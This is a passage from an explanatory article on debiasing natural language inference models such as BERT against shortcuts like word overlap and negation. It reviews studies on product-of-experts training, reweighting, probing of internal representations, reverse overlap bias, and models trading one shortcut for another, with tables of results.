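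With the product of experts using TinyBERT, the subsequence pairs rose from 55% to 61% and the constituent pairs from 59% to 70%. As with the named corrections, the overlap pairs did not contribute to the improvement. They averaged about 73% over the two labels, compared with roughly 76% for ordinary BERT, as implied by the published averages.

Debiasing without naming the shortcut may work better on other datasets, because correcting for one shortcut can push a model towards another. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets without further tuning. Confidence regularisation with overlap features improved accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. With the small-sample model, accuracy rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average. These gains are small, but they are consistent with the small-sample model having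 learned several shortcuts at once.

Sanh and colleagues' results on other datasets were more mixed. After training on SNLI, the product of experts raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set that covers many kinds of inference.

### Are shortcuts really learned first?

Both methods assume that a model learns shortcuts before it learns the task. Utama and colleagues tested this by adding a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI examples. Each number stood for a label, usually the correct one. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the number was right and almost 0% on those where it was wrong. This happened even when the number was right only 60% of the time.

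A planted number is about as easy as a cue can be, so this does not prove much about overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) provide better evidence in *Looking at the Overlooked*, where they looked for the origin of the overlap shortcut. They put each NLI pair into a sentence with a gap that BERT could fill with "yes", "maybe" or "no", so they could test BERT before any NLI training and again after training on a small number of examples.

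| Training examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

BERT had no preference for entailment before training, but after 32 examples, when it could hardly do NLI, it labelled almost every HANS pair as entailment. It may have been predicting entailment too often in general at that point. But a model that always predicted entailment could not have reached 61% on MNLI with 512 examples, so by then BERT must have been responding to something about the HANS pairs, most likely the overlap. Choosing training examples with a balanced range of overlap raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs only slightly, to 15.8% after 512 examples.

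So poor models learn the overlap shortcut early. The method also needs them to learn little else, but this holds less well. Utama and colleagues trained ten models on small samples, using different random seeds, and tested them on MNLI examples that a simple overlap model gets wrong. A model that relied only on overlap in the same way would score 0% on these examples. Nine of the ten scored between 56% and 59%, and the tenth failed to learn anything. Other shortcuts, such as negation, could account for part of that score, but the models had probably also learned some of the task.

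A bias-only model that learns too much can harm the main model. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger versions, up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs but only 3% on entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger bias-only model had solved most of the training examples, so the main model learned mainly from the bias-only model's mistakes and ended up contradicting its predictions.

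A third assumption is that the main model would have used the same shortcut on the same examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and a fact-checking dataset. For around a third to a half of the examples, the biased model did not predict what the main model would do, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the text. They conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data. The finding covers both small bias-only models and those that see only part of the input, so it is also a problem for corrections that name the shortcut.

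### Three kinds of confident mistake

The method learns most from examples that the poor model gets confidently wrong. It treats them as exceptions to a shortcut, but a poor model can also be wrong because an example is difficult or mislabeled. The following examples are invented.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label in the data | Why the poor model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | Not entailed | It relies on overlap |
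| The box holds eleven eggs. | The box holds less than a dozen eggs. | Entailed | It does not know what a dozen is |
| The dog is asleep on the sofa. | The dog is asleep. | Not entailed | The label is wrong |

If the poor model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 in all three cases, reweighting gives each example a weight of 0.9, because the probability alone does not distinguish them.

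Extra weight on the second example probably does no harm, since the main model should learn what a dozen is. Extra weight on the third is dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels. The poor model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on 670 examples and 0.1 on the other 330, which include all 20 errors. The total weight is 670 × 0.1 + 330 × 0.9 = 364, of which the errors make up 18. Their share of the training signal rises from 2% to about 5%.

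Sanh and colleagues checked where their weak model's confident mistakes fell on a *data map*, which sorts training examples by how a model's predictions for them change during training. Most were among the examples that are never learned, a group that earlier work had found to contain many wrong labels. Debiasing with a weak model of the whole task gives extra weight to wrong labels wherever that model is confident, while a bias-only model built from overlap features does this only on pairs where overlap is informative.

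Rajaee and colleagues tested how much the genuine exceptions matter, using a related method that finds *forgettable* examples, which a simple word-averaging model either never learns or learns and then forgets. Training BERT on all of MNLI and then again on the roughly 66,000 forgettable examples raised its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 55.9%. When the researchers removed the 782 forgettable examples most like HANS, those with complete overlap and a non-entailment label, accuracy was still 50.3%.

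They conclude that such examples are not the main reason the method works. That seems right for BERT, which kept about four fifths of its gain without them. The conclusion is a little too strong for RoBERTa. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 48.2% with ordinary training and 69.7% with the method. Removing all 6,350 non-entailed examples with at least 80% overlap lowered it to 60.8%, a loss of about two fifths of the gain. Still, most of the benefit came from examples that do not obviously contradict the overlap shortcut, and it is unclear what the models learned from them.

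### Is the shortcut still inside the model?

A HANS score measures only a model's answers. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov examined what debiasing left in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that BERT computes for a pair of sentences and passes to its final classification layer.

They used a *probe*, a small classifier that receives only these numbers and is trained to predict the answer to a question about the original text. One question was whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and another was whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. The answer was "yes" for half of the examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, which makes it hard to compute the overlap within the probe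 itself.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure, because a probe may reach 90% easily or only after many examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore measured how many bits it takes to send someone all the answers, if the receiver already has the representations:

1. Send the answers for a first small batch without any help, at one bit each.
2. Train the probe on that batch and use its probabilities to encode the next batch. An answer to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.
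3. Train the probe again on everything sent so far, and continue until all the answers are through.

If $L$ is the total number of bits for $n$ answers, the *compression* is

$$C = \frac{n}{L}$$

A compression of 1 means the representations did not help. At a compression of 4, a thousand answers take 250 bits instead of 1,000. Compression is higher when the probe learns quickly, so a high value means the information is easy to extract.

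The table shows compression for models trained on MNLI, next to their accuracy in per cent on the matching non-entailed HANS pairs.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before NLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
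| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, small-sample model | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

Ordinary NLI training makes overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes it even easier. The model with the best HANS scores in the table also has the highest compression. Compression rose further when the researchers strengthened the focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

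The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation improved accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. Across models, improvement on the challenge set correlated positively with compression in six of seven comparisons. The seventh was negation in MNLI, where compression rose even for some models that did not improve on the hard examples. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so each is weak evidence on its own.

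### Knowing about overlap and relying on it

Greater extractability does not show that debiasing failed. To compare two sentences, a model has to detect which words match, so a good NLI model should probably represent overlap clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. Probing also does not show whether the model uses the extracted information.

If the innocent explanation were right and debiased models had simply become better at comparing sentences, other linguistic information should also have become clearer. Mendelson and Belinkov probed for nine such properties, including the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular or plural. Compression was slightly higher for most of them than with ordinary training, but the difference was generally no larger than the variation between runs. The increase for overlap was much larger.

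The training methods may explain the difference. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, the product of experts taught the main model to cancel the bias-only model's mistakes, which requires detecting when the cue is present. If the same happens with overlap, a debiased model tracks overlap closely to counteract it. This would explain why a stronger focal loss makes overlap easier to extract and why many debiased models reject entailed HANS pairs.

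People who only use the model's answers should judge it by those answers. But if a developer trains the model further, it could learn to use a cue it represents clearly if that cue helps predict the labels in the new data. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this, but it is a good reason to run the challenge set again after any further training.

### Rejecting pairs that share few words

HANS contains only pairs with complete overlap, so it cannot test for the opposite error of rejecting true hypotheses that share few words with the premise. Rajaee and colleagues call this error the *reverse* word-overlap bias.

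They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, with the examples sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
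| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The familiar shortcut appears only in the top row. When the hypothesis has even one word that isn't in the premise, BERT gets most non-entailed pairs right. That word is often what makes the hypothesis false, as when "two men" becomes "two women", so these pairs may be easier than pairs that only rearrange the premise's words. The opposite error, labeling an entailed pair as non-entailed, is spread over many more pairs. BERT misses over a third of the entailed pairs in the band from 0.2 to 0.4 and nearly half in the band below it.

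Not all of this is a shortcut, because entailed pairs with few shared words are harder. One pairs the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" with a hypothesis about "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface". A model that does not connect a table with a flat surface will reject the pair even if it has no bias against low overlap. If vocabulary is part of the problem, RoBERTa's stronger pretraining should help, and RoBERTa does better than BERT on entailed pairs in every band below complete overlap. The non-entailed pairs are also easier here, since many of the hypotheses have little to do with the premise. One could separate the shortcut from the difficulty of the pairs by replacing words in entailed pairs with synonyms that the model has been shown to recognize.

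Rajaee and colleagues then tested three debiasing methods that do not require naming the shortcut: training for 20 passes over the data instead of three, training again on forgettable examples, and the product of experts with TinyBERT. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29.3% to 32.6% with longer training, 55.9% with retraining on forgettable examples, and 62.2% with the product of experts. On SNLI pairs with low overlap, the three methods did about as well as ordinary training, and sometimes worse on the entailed pairs.

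This result is disappointing for methods that are supposed to correct whatever is easy to learn, though they can still help. On WANLI, a newer dataset designed to have fewer shortcuts, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6%. But a developer who looked only at HANS would have concluded that the overlap problem was mostly under control.

A person who names the shortcut could just as easily miss the reverse error. The instruction "Do not treat complete overlap as evidence of entailment" covers only the top row of the table, while "Overlap should not count either way" covers the whole range. A bias-only model that receives the percentage of shared words can learn both directions from the data.

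### Trading one shortcut for another

In real datasets nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts, so it is hard to know what a model turns to when one of them stops paying off. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small tasks in which they controlled both the task and the cues. Three used pairs of number sequences and three used sentences. Each dataset contained two planted shortcuts:

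- A particular number or word went with one of the labels. The researchers debiased the model against this cue.
- A match between the two sequences or sentences, such as the same last number or the same added phrase, went with one of the labels. The debiasing methods knew nothing about this cue.

The first cue is a word-level shortcut, and the second is a relational shortcut, the kind word-level feedback cannot express. The table shows how often BERT's prediction agreed with the second cue. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence, and 1 means it determined every prediction.

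| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Which sequence has the larger sum (first five numbers) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Whether such a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
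| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Which person a pronoun refers to | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The correction worked on the cue it targeted. Reweighting and the product of experts reduced agreement with that cue from at least 0.85 to about 0.5 in every task. But reliance on the matching cue rose, to nearly 1 in the tasks that BERT found hardest. Only confidence regularisation lowered it, slightly and in three tasks, but this method also reduced reliance on the targeted cue less. No method improved accuracy much on test examples without either cue.

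A developer who tested only the targeted word would have seen complete success, even though the model relied on overlap more than before. Ravichander and colleagues found similar results with DeBERTa, a stronger model, on the three sentence tasks. They also found that wrong labels made models trained with reweighting or the product of experts depend more on the hidden cue.

There were only two planted cues and both were unusually reliable, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real data. A correction that doesn't name the shortcut also targets more than one cue, but Ravichander and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to it. The targeted cue can stand for everything the weak model has learned, and the hidden cue for a shortcut that was slightly too difficult for it. For example, TinyBERT can learn to use overlap and negation but might not learn a grammatical pattern.

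They also trained models on data in which the targeted word was the only shortcut. On the task of comparing first numbers, reweighting raised accuracy on clean examples from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the pronoun task, every method stayed between 50% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the shortcut did not teach BERT what a pronoun refers to.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

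Reading a poor model's mistakes is useful even without using the model to train a main one. Sanh and colleagues took the 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got most confidently wrong and sorted them by hand. TinyBERT wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words. In one such pair, the premise was "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary", and the hypothesis was the same claim about Democrats.

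The researchers already knew about the two shortcuts they were looking for, so finding them was not quite a discovery. But they also noticed, without looking for it, that words such as "dull" and "boring" in the hypothesis often went with a wrong prediction of contradiction. A person reading a list of mistakes sees whole examples, including their length, order and overlap, and can name the shortcut and build a bias-only model for it. Reading the list is also the only way to find wrong labels before training gives them extra weight.

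Two comparisons make the list more trustworthy. A long premise and hypothesis may share five words by chance, so the person should count how often the same pattern occurs in a random sample of the training data. The person should also run the main model on the same examples, because a small model's shortcuts do not always carry over to a large one. If the main model gets the examples right, there may be nothing to correct.

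The study of reverse overlap suggests another check, which is to plot the main model's accuracy for each label against properties that a program can measure, such as overlap, length or the position of the answer. A person can try a dozen or so properties without suspecting a particular shortcut in advance. A gap between the labels that widens as the property's value changes is a warning sign. It may also mean that the examples get harder, so the next step is to change the property in some examples without changing the correct label. This requires only the model's answers, so it works equally well for a commercial language model that the person cannot retrain.

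All of these checks need examples in which the shortcut fails. A cue that is always right in the training data never causes a mistake there, so a person reading a list of mistakes would not find it. It will only show up in data from another source, so Utama and colleagues' test on four other datasets is worth copying even when a model looks fine on its own dataset.
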